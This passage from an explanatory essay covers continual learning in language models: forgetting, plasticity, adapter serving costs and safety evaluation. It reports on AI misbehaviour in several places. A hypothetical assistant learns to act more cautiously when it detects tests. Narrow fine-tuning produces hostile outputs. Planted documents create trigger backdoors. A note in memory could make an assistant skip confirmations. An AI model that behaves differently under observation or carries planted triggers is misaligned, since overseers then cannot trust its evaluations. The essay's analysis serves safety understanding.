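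Their most demanding test used ten Atari games, which the network played in random order, returning to each several times. Each game could add at most 1 point to the total score, for playing at human level or better. Under ordinary training the total never reached 1, because learning each new game erased what the network had learned from the last. With EWC the network learned to play several games, though it scored less than ten separate networks would have. Other features of the agent also helped. It kept a store of recent experience for each game, had a few weights specific to each game, and used a separate component to work out which game it was playing. The EWC penalty for a game took effect only after the agent had played 20 million frames of it.

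Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the original study under the same title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. On variants of the digit tasks, they confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting and makes new tasks slightly harder to learn. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato found EWC much less effective. On their rotated digits, it reached 55% accuracy with one pass over each task and 61% with five, far below their own method, and took longer to train. Although they were testing a competing method under conditions they had chosen, the gap is large.

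A penalty on changing weights also preserves what the network has learned, whether or not it is still useful. If the network has learned to report in euros and the firm goes back to dollars, the penalty will make the correction harder. With replay, someone can at least remove the old reports from the stored data.

### A fast store and a slow one

The third remedy comes from research on the brain. Damage to the hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, disrupts recent memories but leaves old ones intact. In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) used this fact to argue that the brain has two learning systems. The hippocampus first stores a new experience, then repeatedly reinstates the memory in the neocortex, the brain's large outer layer, whose connections change a little each time. They proposed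 that old memories survive the loss of the hippocampus because they rest on the accumulation of these small changes.

The two-weight model helps explain this division of labour. If a network changes its weights a great deal for one new example, it damages what it knew. If it changes them only a little, it must be trained on the example many times, mixed in with others, and most events don't recur that often. A second store solves this by keeping the example and presenting it repeatedly. McClelland and Goddard, in *Considerations arising from a complementary learning systems perspective on hippocampus and neocortex*, describe the hippocampus as replaying new episodes to the neocortex in between ongoing experience, which allows the neocortex to generalize across them as it learns. The fast store itself avoids overwriting by using separate groups of neurons for separate memories, but this does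 little to reveal what the memories have in common.

An assistant with a memory file already has a rough counterpart to the fast store, but it lacks the transfer to the slow one. Dorovatas and colleagues propose adding that transfer. The assistant would use its stored experience immediately through the context window. Periodically, while idle, it would also replay the store and train the main model on what is generally useful in it. Their position paper reports no working system.

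Using two stores still leaves difficulties in each store and in the transfer between them. The fast store keeps growing unless something prunes or compresses it, and compression can discard the one detail that matters, as it did with the parent company's software. If the fast store is itself a small neural network that updates constantly, catastrophic forgetting can occur there, as Dorovatas and colleagues concede. The slow store has to learn new material without losing the old, so it still needs replay or penalties. The system also needs a rule for choosing what to store in the weights. That rule might include a better way of checking a balance sheet, but it would exclude the analyst's format.

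### When a network stops learning

A network could remember everything it has learned and still lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things. Researchers detect forgetting by retesting the network on old tasks, and loss of plasticity by measuring how well it learns each new one.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues ran the most thorough tests of this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024). They took 1,000 categories of 700 images each from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Each task was to tell two categories apart, such as cats and houses. The network went over 1,200 training images 250 times and was tested on 200 others before moving on to the next pair. A thousand categories allow about half a million pairs, so the tasks never ran out, and on average they got no harder. Early on, networks classified up to 88% of the test images correctly.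 By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a linear network, which has no hidden layers, or even worse. The learning rate and other settings affected when the decline began, but it was severe across a wide range of settings.

A second experiment used CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories. The network began with five categories and received five more at a time, keeping access to all the old images so that forgetting would not affect the results. Dohare and colleagues compared it with a network that was retrained from scratch at each stage. The continually trained network was more accurate at first but began to fall behind after 40 categories. By the time both had trained on all 100, its earlier training had left it 5 percentage points less accurate than the fresh network.

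In a third, a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk while the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm (one that learns from rewards) did well until the first change and then kept getting worse. Even when the friction stayed the same, the robot improved for about 3 million steps, but then its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing every attempt. As the robot's behaviour changed, so did the data it was learning from.

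Three things happened inside the networks as they declined. More and more units went dead, meaning they output zero for every input. A dead unit passes no error signal back, so the weights leading into it stop changing. In one long series of tasks on scrambled digits, up to a quarter of the units died. The average size of the weights also grew, which tends to slow learning. And the surviving units became more alike, so the network had less variety to draw on when learning something new. A fresh network has small, random, varied weights, and training gradually removes those advantages.

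Continual backpropagation, the remedy Dohare and colleagues propose, restores some of them. Backpropagation is the standard procedure for working out how each weight should change. The new version also keeps a running score of how useful each unit is:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's output and the sum runs over its outgoing weights, so a unit that is rarely active or barely connected scores low. Every so often, the algorithm resets the unit with the lowest score. It gives the incoming weights new random values and sets the outgoing weights to zero, so that the reset doesn't disturb what the network already does. The reset unit's score starts at zero, so the algorithm exempts it from another reset for a while. Resets are rare, with about one every 200 updates in the 512-unit last layer of the CIFAR-100 network.

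With this change, the network showed no loss of plasticity on CIFAR-100 and got the best results on the ImageNet tasks. The robot also kept improving, but the method needed a mild penalty on large weights, because it was otherwise very sensitive to its settings. Dohare and colleagues conclude that gradient descent isn't enough and that lasting plasticity requires a continual random element. But on their ImageNet tasks, a penalty on large weights alone, with no random element, kept the network learning for at least 5,000 tasks. That penalty worked less well on the scrambled digits, where units kept dying.

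These networks were much smaller than language models, which Dohare and colleagues say were too expensive to test systematically. The loss was also milder in larger networks, and they note that it may not appear over a small number of tasks. Richard Sutton, a co-author, argues much more broadly that intelligence depends on learning from experience, but these experiments support only the narrower claim that networks trained with standard methods gradually get worse at learning.

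### Plasticity in language models

The best test on language models so far is in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026), a preprint from the AI company Zyphra. The researchers trained eight models with between 5 million and 314 million weights (not counting those that encode the vocabulary) on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, using 5 billion tokens of each, then repeated the cycle with fresh text. At the end of each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly it improved. They then discarded the copy, so that Vietnamese was always new to the model.

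At first, practice on other languages helped most of the models. The largest became more than 1.5% better at learning Vietnamese, by their measure. Then the trend reversed. The two smallest models got worse from the first cycle on, and the one with 83 million weights after the seventh. All eight declined eventually. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a formula to the turning points,

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

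where P is the number of weights and T is the number of 5-billion-token tasks before the decline starts (the fitted exponent is 0.8269). Doubling the size of the model postpones the decline by about 77%, so size helps but with diminishing returns. For a model with a billion weights the formula gives 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, and for one with 7 billion about 9 trillion.

Three of the smaller models also declined when all eight languages were mixed throughout, so abrupt changes of task aren't the whole cause. The full cause remains unclear. Dead or nearly dead units, growing weights and malfunctioning attention heads (the parts that select relevant earlier tokens) all appeared, but none matched the decline in every model.

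*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) provides some independent support at larger scale. The researchers took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion weights, saved at different stages of training, and fine-tuned them to follow instructions. After fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens performed up to 3% worse than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, even though it had performed better before. Models with 7 billion weights showed no such effect up to 3 trillion tokens, which fits the formula.

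This may not be the same phenomenon. Springer and colleagues call it catastrophic overtraining and attribute it to growing fragility, meaning that the same change to the weights does more harm the longer a model has trained. That sounds more like forgetting. When they taught OLMo-1B to handle images, the longest-trained version learned the new task as well as versions with less training but lost more of its other abilities. In the instruction-following tests, though, models that had trained longer also did worse on the new task.

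The practical importance of this is easy to overstate. Springer and colleagues mention that Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens. By the formula, a model of that size reaches the turning point at roughly 10 trillion, yet developers routinely fine-tune Llama 3 8B with good results. Past the turning point a model learns a bit less efficiently, and it may take much more training before anyone notices. A finance team's corrections would never amount to trillions of tokens. A developer that keeps updating one model for years, as Cursor might with Composer, has more reason to worry. The evidence so far suggests that loss of plasticity is a plausible long-run problem for large language models, but that forgetting is the more immediate one.

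### Why ordinary use is hard to learn from

In nearly all these experiments, someone had prepared the data. Every digit came with the right answer, and every photograph belonged to a known category. The walking robot received a reward at each step based on how far it had moved, and it began each attempt from a standard position. An assistant in a finance department has none of these advantages.

The system receives no label marking most of its work as right or wrong. If the analyst says nothing about a report, it may have been fine, she may have corrected the currency herself, or she may not have opened it. Zheng and colleagues include this uncertainty in their definition of a learning agent, which sees only part of the situation it acts in and receives feedback as a number or as a remark such as "Good job!" Such a remark doesn't identify what the agent did well.

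The results that matter most also arrive late. Reinforcement learning discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so a reward n steps away counts for γⁿ of its value. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used 0.99 for their Atari games. With that value, a reward 500 steps away counts for about 0.7% of its value, and an assistant may well take more than 500 steps between drafting a budget and hearing whether the board accepted it. A γ closer to 1 gives distant rewards more weight, but then each action gets some of the credit for everything that happens over a long period, most of which it didn't affect.

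The assistant also can't try again from the same starting point. When the simulated ant jumps too high, the attempt ends and another begins under the same conditions, so the system can compare thousands of ways of walking. The board meets only once about each report, so nobody will find out how it would have reacted to a different draft. A company with many customers can partly get round this by giving different versions of a product to different users, as Cursor does, but a firm with a single monthly report can't.

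The world also changes without warning. The ant had 2 million steps to get used to each new floor, while a firm may change its rules after three reports. If the analyst stops complaining in June, the assistant may have improved, or the parent company may have replaced its software. As Transformer observes, nothing in the world marks where one chunk of information ends and the next starts. That matters for EWC, which has to work out which weights are important every time the task changes. Dohare and colleagues acknowledge that their ImageNet networks were in effect told when the task changed, because part of the network was reset each time.

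Even when the result is clear, the assistant has to work out which of its actions caused it. Suppose it made 200 choices in preparing a budget, and the board rejected the budget. Each yes-or-no verdict can at best halve the number of choices that might be responsible. Even if exactly one choice was decisive, the board was perfectly consistent, and the assistant could vary its choices freely from one budget to the next, it would need up to eight verdicts to identify that choice, or up to eight years at one budget a year. Real boards are less consistent, and failures often have several causes.

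One sentence of explanation can replace all eight verdicts. "The parent company's software rejects dollars" identifies the choice, the reason and the cases where the rule applies. Unlike a network that learns only from numerical rewards, a language model can use such a sentence immediately. When nobody offers an explanation, it can also guess one from what it knows about finance departments, though the guess will sometimes be wrong. If the assistant wrote the wrong guess in a note, the analyst can find and delete it, but this isn't possible once training has spread the guess across the weights.

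## Serving and testing a model that keeps changing

If an assistant learns from each customer, its provider has to store what it learns and load it whenever that customer returns. The provider also has to decide how long a safety test stays valid as the assistant keeps learning.

### How much memory experience takes up

Llama 3 8B, a small open model, is convenient for working out the cost because Meta published its design in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It has 32 layers, each with eight key-value heads, the parts that fill the key-value cache. For every token, each head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each, and a number usually takes 2 bytes:

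2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or about 131 kB per token

An adapter is much smaller than the full model. For a weight matrix with h rows and d columns, LoRA stores r × (h + d) numbers, where r is the rank, a setting that limits how much the adapter can change. A rank-16 adapter on every linear layer of Llama 3 8B has about 42 million numbers.

| Stored item (Llama 3 8B, 2 bytes per number) | Memory |
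|---|---|
| Cache for one million tokens | 131 GB |
| All the model's weights | 16 GB |
| Rank-16 adapter on every linear layer | 84 MB |

A million tokens of context would take up eight times as much memory as the model itself, though the model wasn't built for contexts that long. The adapter takes up the same memory as 640 tokens of context, or about a page and a half of text. These figures compare only memory use. The cache keeps every token available, while an adapter stores the weight changes from training on those tokens.

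Newer designs need a much smaller cache. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that, at a million tokens, its models need about 2% of the cache of a common design with eight key-value heads of size 128, as in Llama 3 8B. The models merge the entries of several neighbouring tokens into one and store most numbers in 1 byte each. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), layers also share entries, and the main cache uses half a byte per number. This reduces the cache for the full context to 890 bytes per token, or about 0.9 GB for a million tokens. These are the company's own figures, and they don't measure how well a model uses a context that long.

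Adapters, meanwhile, have become larger for some new models. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. An adapter that covers every expert gets large. Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026) report in *InfiniLoRA* that a rank-64 adapter for Qwen3 30B, which has 128 experts per layer, takes up 6.18 GB, a tenth of the size of the model. So an adapter for one current model can take up more memory than a million tokens of context on another. Providers can avoid this by choosing a lower rank or not adapting the experts, but the adapter can then change the model less.

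### Many users and one set of weights

To produce one token, a chip has to read all the model's weights from its memory (or, in a mixture-of-experts model, those in use). It can use each reading for many users at once, which is called batching. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, with one chip and short contexts:

time per token = the larger of pN/B and 2Nb/C

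Here N is the number of weights, p is the number of bytes per weight, B is the number of bytes the chip can read per second, C is the number of calculations it can do per second, and b is the number of requests in the batch. The first term is the time it takes to read the weights, and the second is the time it takes to do the arithmetic.

An Nvidia H100 chip can read roughly 3.3 trillion bytes and do roughly 1,000 trillion calculations a second. At those speeds, reading Llama 3 8B takes 4.8 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one user takes 0.016 milliseconds. The chip could therefore serve about 300 users in the time it needs for one, at a three-hundredth of the cost per token. Real systems fall short of this, but Chen and colleagues also say that a chip needs tens to hundreds of simultaneous requests to work efficiently at this stage.

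Giving each user their own weights would eliminate that saving. For 300 users, separate copies of Llama 3 8B would take up 4.8 TB instead of 16 GB, and the hardware would have to read each copy to serve just one person. For this reason, *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* predicts that the first uses of learned weights will be updates that a provider computes offline and shares among many users, or custom models for companies that can pay for them.

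Long private contexts also reduce the benefit of batching, an effect that Erdil's simple formula leaves out. In Llama 3 8B, the cache for about 122,000 tokens is as large as the weights. At that length, the chip spends as much time reading one user's cache as reading the whole model, and other users can't share that cache.

Adapters keep most of the benefit. If x is the input to a layer, W the shared weights, and A and B the two small matrices of a user's adapter, the output is

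y = xW + xAB

The server computes xW once for the whole batch and then adds each user's xAB. Three hundred rank-16 adapters for Llama 3 8B take up 25 GB. Serving them requires special software because the server can't combine different users' adapters into the same large multiplication (*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, 2026). Even so, *Compress then Serve*, which stores what many adapters have in common only once, reports serving over a thousand of them at 80% of the speed of a single one. In *Scute*, Walker and Baraniuk (2026) served 1,024 customers from one 48 GB graphics card, using even smaller kinds of adapter than LoRA.

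Serving many adapters becomes difficult when the ones in demand don't fit in the chips' memory. Chen and colleagues ran 256 adapters of 1.69 GB each on eight chips, aiming to produce a request's first token within a quarter of a second. When only a small share of the adapters fitted, the slowest 5% of requests waited hundreds of seconds. Their system moves the adapters to separate servers and handles about three times as many requests within strict time limits. *MinT* (2026), from the company Mind Lab, describes a catalogue of a million adapters in ordinary storage, from which the server fetches the few it needs.

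So a provider could probably afford a small personal adapter for every paying customer. Training the adapters costs extra, since the provider also has to keep the training software's working data for each one between updates. But adapters are still cheaper than private copies of the model, and updating in batches is cheaper than updating after every message.

### How a safety test goes out of date

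Before a model is released, its developer and sometimes a government institute test whether it helps with dangerous requests. The results apply to the model as it was on the day of the test. If the weights are frozen, the results stay valid for the model itself until the next release.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) uses a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, to show what changes when a model's weights aren't frozen. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known security holes, and writes secure code by default. After release, its weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions.

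Six months later, CodeBot may have changed in three ways without anyone attacking it or intending the changes. It may have worked with security researchers and learned far more about attacking software than it knew when the testers examined it. It may also refuse less. Users who object to a refusal often have a good reason, so a model that learns from their satisfaction will gradually learn to give in. And it may have learned to recognize tests and act more cautiously during them than in ordinary use.

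The example is hypothetical, and according to the Oxford paper, continual learning at scale is still some way off for leading models. The second change seems the most likely, because it follows directly from training on users' approval. The third is harder to judge, because CodeBot would learn the difference only if its experiences included enough tests.

Six months of notes can change what an assistant does even if its weights stay the same, and a test of the model without those notes doesn't cover the product that customers use. A finance assistant with the note "this user is authorized, skip the confirmation" may behave quite differently from the one that passed testing without it. The argument excludes retrieval and memory features because they leave the weights alone, which understates the problems notes can cause. Notes do differ from weight changes in that a tester can read them, or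 repeat the test with and without them.

### Narrow training with wide effects

CodeBot's refusals matter more because training a model on one subject can change its behavior on others, as fine-tuning experiments show. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole the assistant didn't mention. On a selected set of questions about other subjects, the model then gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should rule over people, while the original model never did. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on this work, notes that the effect didn't arise when the training examples contained secure code, or when the requests presented the insecure code as teaching material.

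Those two controls are reassuring for most firms, whose reports and emails resemble the secure code more than the insecure code. But a product that learns from work its users approve will sometimes learn from bad work, such as a budget that hid a loss.

Ordinary data can do damage too. In an earlier experiment, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a standard set of harmless instructions and answers, and the share of harmful requests it complied with rose from about 5% to about 30%. This looks like forgetting, and the lost ability is refusal. The Oxford paper argues that continual learning in general carries this risk, because refusal training is stored in the same weights as everything else and nothing protects it from later updates.

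Reading the training data beforehand may not reveal what a model will learn from it. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues (2025) told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the lists. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect appeared when both models had the same starting weights and mostly didn't when their starting weights differed. When a developer trains each new version of a model on the last version's output, the two versions usually have the same starting weights.

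In all these experiments, researchers fine-tuned a model once and then tested it. They didn't follow a product through months of small updates, so the results show that drift is possible but not how fast it would happen in practice.

### False and hostile data

If a system learns from its users, some of them can deliberately teach it bad behaviour. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights on data that included planted documents. About 250 of these documents were enough to teach every model to output gibberish in response to a trigger phrase, even though the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The experiment tested only this simple behaviour, and it tested initial training rather than updates after release. But the result suggests that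 diluting bad data with a lot of good data is a weak defence.

External memory has the same problem in a simpler form. An assistant that summarizes emails might save a false statement from one of them as a fact and act on it weeks later. If several users share a memory, one person's false entry can affect the others. The common precautions are to record where each note came from, keep customers' notes apart, and ask a person before saving anything that changes the assistant's permissions. Similar precautions work for training data only until the model is trained on it. After that, the provider can find out which documents it used, but generally can't determine how each one changed the weights.

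### Inspecting, deleting and undoing

The Oxford paper says that nobody knows how to reliably remove something harmful from a model's weights. That is broadly right, but how far it holds depends on whose weights they are.

Suppose the analyst leaves the firm and asks it to delete her personal data, as European law entitles her to do in many circumstances. If the assistant kept notes, someone can search them for her name. The search may miss summaries and other notes that repeat what she said without naming her, but a person can check the result.

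If the firm has its own adapter, deleting the adapter removes everything the assistant learned through it, including what it learned from her colleagues. To remove only her part, the firm would have to go back to the last version before her data came in and repeat all the later training without it. This requires keeping the old versions and all the later training data, and keeping so much data is itself a privacy risk. If a provider has trained her remarks into weights that all its customers share, it would have to roll back and retrain the whole model. In the worst case, another customer might also get the model to reproduce her remarks.

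Undoing a bad update is easier than removing one person's data. *MinT* freezes each update as a numbered version of the adapter, and evaluation, use and rollback all refer to that version. A provider can then trace an answer to the version that gave it and switch back to an earlier one within moments. Rolling back also discards any improvements from later updates, whereas if the learning is stored as notes, the provider can delete the one bad entry and keep the rest.

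### What the rules already say

According to the Oxford paper, current rules, including the EU AI Act, assume that development ends where deployment begins. This is only partly true of the Act, which mentions systems that continue to learn after they reach the market. Its provisions on such systems concern high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. An assistant that formats monthly reports would probably fall outside them.

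If hiring software recommends applicants and then learns from who got hired, it learns partly from its own recommendations, and any bias in them can grow. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers to build such systems in a way that eliminates the risk of these feedback loops or reduces it as far as possible, and to mitigate any loops that remain.

Under Article 43, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. In many cases the provider carries out the assessment itself. A system that is substantially modified needs a new assessment. But for a system that continues to learn, a change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider predetermined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

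The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed version of this idea for medical devices, the predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer submits the plan with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, tumour-detection software could learn to handle images from a new scanner, provided it reaches the accuracy stated in the plan on a specified kind of test data. The FDA's guidance covers automatic updates and updates that differ between hospitals. The FDA advises manufacturers to include only a limited number of specific changes that they can verify.

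Both approaches suit a product whose maker knows what the product will learn. They suit a general assistant much less, because it is meant to learn things on the job that nobody can list in advance. A provider could still set limits in advance on how the assistant changes, by listing the tests that every new version must pass and the tasks it must never take on.

An opinion piece in Mint (2026), by a technology lawyer, proposes dividing the liability instead. The developer would have to build safeguards that survive later learning, and whoever deploys the model would be strictly liable for what it learns after that, much as a household is responsible for the wiring behind its electricity meter. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a household can hire an electrician to inspect the wiring, while a law firm has no comparable way to check whether a year of updates has weakened a model's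 refusals. The piece also warns that rules based on a model's size would miss small models that become dangerous by learning, which is a fair objection to using size alone.

### Staged release, repeated tests and fixed limits

In a staged release, the provider gives an update to a small share of users, compares results, and extends it only if nothing goes wrong. This works for a model that everyone shares, even one that changes as often as Cursor's, but it works badly for personal adapters, because each has only one user and the provider can't try the update on a few users first.

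A provider can retest every personal adapter after each update, but this takes many test conversations. Suppose an update makes the assistant do something harmful in one conversation out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it. To be 95% sure of catching it, the provider needs about 30,000 conversations per adapter after every update. It could reduce the testing by checking a sample of adapters, or by running the full test only on those whose behaviour has changed most. It also has to keep the tests out of the data the model learns from. Otherwise, the Oxford paper warns, the model may learn to pass the tests instead of to be safe.

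The Oxford paper also suggests limits on drift, with a new evaluation whenever a model moves too far from its tested state. That distance is hard to measure. In the two-weight model described earlier, the second weight can change by any amount without affecting task A, while the same change to the first weight could ruin it. A limit on the total change in the weights would treat the two alike. Providers could instead measure how much the answers to a fixed set of questions have changed, which is closer to what matters but would miss changes in the answers to other questions.

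They also suggest separating the stable parts of a system, which hold its safety behaviour, from the parts that learn. Adapters leave the main weights fixed, but this doesn't guarantee that the safety behaviour survives. The output is the sum of xW and xAB, so an adapter can cancel a refusal that the main weights would have produced. Betley and colleagues used LoRA for the open models in their study, and the bad behaviour still spread. A separate model that checks the assistant's answers and never learns from users would be a firmer division, though it can only catch what it recognizes.

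Researchers may one day be able to check directly whether the mechanisms behind refusals have survived an update, but the tools don't exist yet. Until then, the most practical arrangement is probably to save up updates, test each batch as a numbered version, and keep the previous version ready to restore. This slows learning. If the finance team's assistant gets new weights every Friday, a correction made on Monday won't be in the weights until Friday, and the assistant will have to rely on a note in the meantime.

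## The view that context and stored notes are enough

Several people who build or follow these models think a model with frozen weights, a long context window and well-kept notes will do most or all of what others hope to get from weight updates. If a note can replace a weight update until Friday, it might replace it indefinitely, and the firm wouldn't need the Friday update.

### What its supporters have said

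Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for this view in two interviews. In the first, Big Technology Podcast's *AI’s Potential, OpenAI Rivalry, GenAI Business, Doomerism* (2025), the host asked about Patel's complaint that language models are stuck with the abilities they have on release. Amodei began by supposing that nobody ever fixes this. He imagined a Nobel prize-winning biologist who can't absorb anything from a new textbook, and said that ten million such biologists would be limited but would still make a lot of breakthroughs.

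He then argued that real models are less limited than that, because they learn within the context window. He saw no reason why a window couldn't hold 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime, and thought such a window would fill many of the gaps, though not all. He said reasoning had also looked like a fundamental obstacle two years earlier, before reinforcement learning overcame it. He added that there was perhaps already some evidence that continual learning was another problem "that is not as difficult as it seems".

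Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that in-context learning is "kind of like human on-the-job learning, but a little weaker" and more short-term. He said that broad training and in-context learning together "may just be enough" for a "country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for a huge number of AIs at the level of Nobel laureates. He wasn't sure, and said there might be gaps. Anthropic was also working on a single model that learns on the job, and he thought this had a good chance of succeeding within a year or two.

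Two claims are easily confused here. The weaker is that frozen models will transform the economy even if they never learn from use. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with that, as Transformer reports. The much stronger claim is that context and notes can do everything that learning on the job does for a person. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI comes close to it when he writes that further scaling will give "something indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". Amodei is confident of the weaker claim but only hopeful about the stronger one, which is the one that would make weight updates unnecessary.

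Sholto Douglas predicts that continual learning will have a satisfying solution in 2026, but he doesn't specify a method. If he is right, better notes and longer contexts are more likely to be the reason than weight updates for each user.

### The argument step by step

Patel opposes this view, but his June 2026 essay gives one of the clearest statements of the reasoning behind it. He thinks the leading companies are betting on training a model on millions of tasks with checkable answers, in thousands of different practice environments. The bet is that the model will pick up general problem-solving habits, such as how to keep going for weeks on an open-ended task despite mistakes and ambiguity.

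This training is very inefficient. Patel estimates that models are a millionth as efficient as people at learning from examples. But the developer pays for the training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. A training run that cost $1 billion and served 10 billion sessions would add ten cents to the cost of each. On this view, the efficiency that matters is how quickly the model learns within a session, and that has been improving. The analyst needs to correct the currency only once per session, however many training examples the model needed to learn to follow such corrections.

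The next step is to make the session longer. Employers often say that a new employee takes six months or more to become useful. If six months of experience fit in the context window, the model would have that experience without any change to its weights.

By a rough estimate, someone who listened to speech for eight hours a day, at 150 words a minute, would hear 72,000 words a day, or about 96,000 tokens. Over 125 working days, that comes to 12 million tokens, about twelve times what a million-token window can hold. Amodei's 100 million words would be about 133 million tokens. At the 890 bytes per token that DeepSeek reports for V4.1-Flash, their cache would take up about 120 GB, so storage alone doesn't rule out a context that long.

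But a busy agent takes in text much faster than a person does. The post *Prosaic Continual Learning* imagines an agent that uses 500,000 tokens of context per task and does ten tasks a day. In 125 days it would go through 625 million tokens, nearly five times Amodei's lifetime of words. Nobody proposes to keep all of that in context, so the argument depends on notes as well as long contexts.

In the post's scheme, the model finishes a task and then writes two things. Short notes, such as the language a company prefers, stay in the context window permanently. Detailed documentation of what it did and learned goes on disk, where later sessions can look it up. The short notes gradually fill the window:

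days until full = (window − room for the task) / (tasks per day × tokens kept per task)

With a window of a million tokens and 1,000 tokens kept per task, this gives 500,000 / 10,000 = 50 days. According to the post, these numbers are made up but pessimistic, since most notes could simply point to a document. At 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last 500 days. Before then the developer will have released a new model, which inherits the notes and compresses them. Notes carry over to the new model as they are, whereas an adapter trained for the old one would normally need retraining. The post therefore questions whether true continual learning is needed for anything more in practice.

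The formula assumes that a model works as well with a full window as with an empty one. If the model works well only up to 150,000 tokens and a task needs 100,000 of them, notes added at 10,000 tokens a day would fill the remaining space in five days.

### A coding job that takes three days

Suppose the firm asks a coding agent to rewrite the program that sends the finance team's figures to the parent company every night. The rewrite takes from Monday to Wednesday. On Monday the agent reads the old code and the logs. After several failed attempts, it works out that the parent company's server loses any file that arrives between midnight and one o'clock, so it schedules the transfer for 2 a.m.

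At this stage the agent still has everything word for word. Amodei gives the example of a new programmer who might need six months to understand a codebase that the model simply reads into its context window. But the window is filling up, mostly with the contents of files. In Isabella He's (2026) demonstration in *Context engineering*, an Anthropic guide, file contents made up 96% of the context at the end of a long research task.

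The remedy that takes the least compute is to clear old tool results, because no model has to run. The software substitutes a short placeholder for the text of a file the agent opened earlier, but keeps the record that the agent opened it. By default, Anthropic's version starts clearing at 100,000 tokens and keeps the three most recent results. The agent can reopen a file if it needs it again, but it can't recover a log that the server has since overwritten.

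Compaction goes further, because it also replaces the conversation and the agent's own reasoning. It starts by default at 150,000 tokens, according to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Compaction*. The model summarizes the session, with instructions to include the current state, the next steps and what it has learned, and the system then drops everything before the summary. Developers can substitute their own instructions, for example to preserve variable names. AWS's *Compaction* lists a newer version, labeled September 2026.

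Isabella He gives an example of the detail that compaction can lose. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read eight invented review articles on animals used in research on ageing, each about 41,000 tokens long. Compaction reduced these more than 300,000 tokens to a summary of 2,783. A search of the summary found all three of the central facts it looked for, such as the lifespan of a laboratory worm, but none of the three figures from the appendix tables. This was a single run with six questions chosen to show the contrast, and the check looked only for strings such as "18", which could appear by accident, so the result illustrates the loss but doesn't measure it. In the firm's case, the summary might keep "transfer runs at 2 a.m." and leave out why.

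Before that happens, the agent can save the reason in a memory file. If the model has a memory tool, Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) testing software, warns it to do so before each compaction, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*. With Anthropic's memory tool, Claude checks a directory of its own notes before starting a task, and can create, edit and delete files there. If the agent wrote down on Monday which hour to avoid, it will still have that note in a fresh session on Tuesday, but it will lose anything it didn't think worth writing down.

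A full account of Monday's failed attempts would be too long to load every time, so the agent leaves it in the documentation and searches for it when needed. The agent might also turn the episode into a skill file, which is a folder of instructions and resources for one kind of task, here sending files to the parent company. It opens the folder only when a task calls for it, so a large collection of skills takes up little room in the context. A skill file can contain a working script as well as advice, but a person or model must first be able to spell out the skill.

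In all these methods, engineers decide at least part of how the context is managed. A more recent approach trains the model to manage its own context. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes Context-Folding, in which an agent opens a separate branch for a subtask, then keeps only a short summary of the result. This can make the active context ten times smaller. The agent could investigate the server in a branch and bring back one sentence. The main session would never contain the failed attempts, so a wrong conclusion would be harder to notice.

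### How accuracy holds up in long contexts

This would matter less if models could use a full context window reliably. Isabella He says that recall declines as a context grows, a problem commonly called "context rot", and that 320,000 tokens is well inside the range where this happens. The models in question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, accept up to a million tokens.

Anthropic's default for compaction suggests the same thing. It starts at 150,000 tokens, 15% of the window of those two models, and the company says compaction is not only for staying under the limit, because models struggle to stay focused across a long history. But cost is another reason to start early, since the model has to process the whole context at every turn, and UK AISI's default is to compact only when the window is 90% full. Default settings are also much weaker evidence than accuracy scores at different context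 lengths would be.

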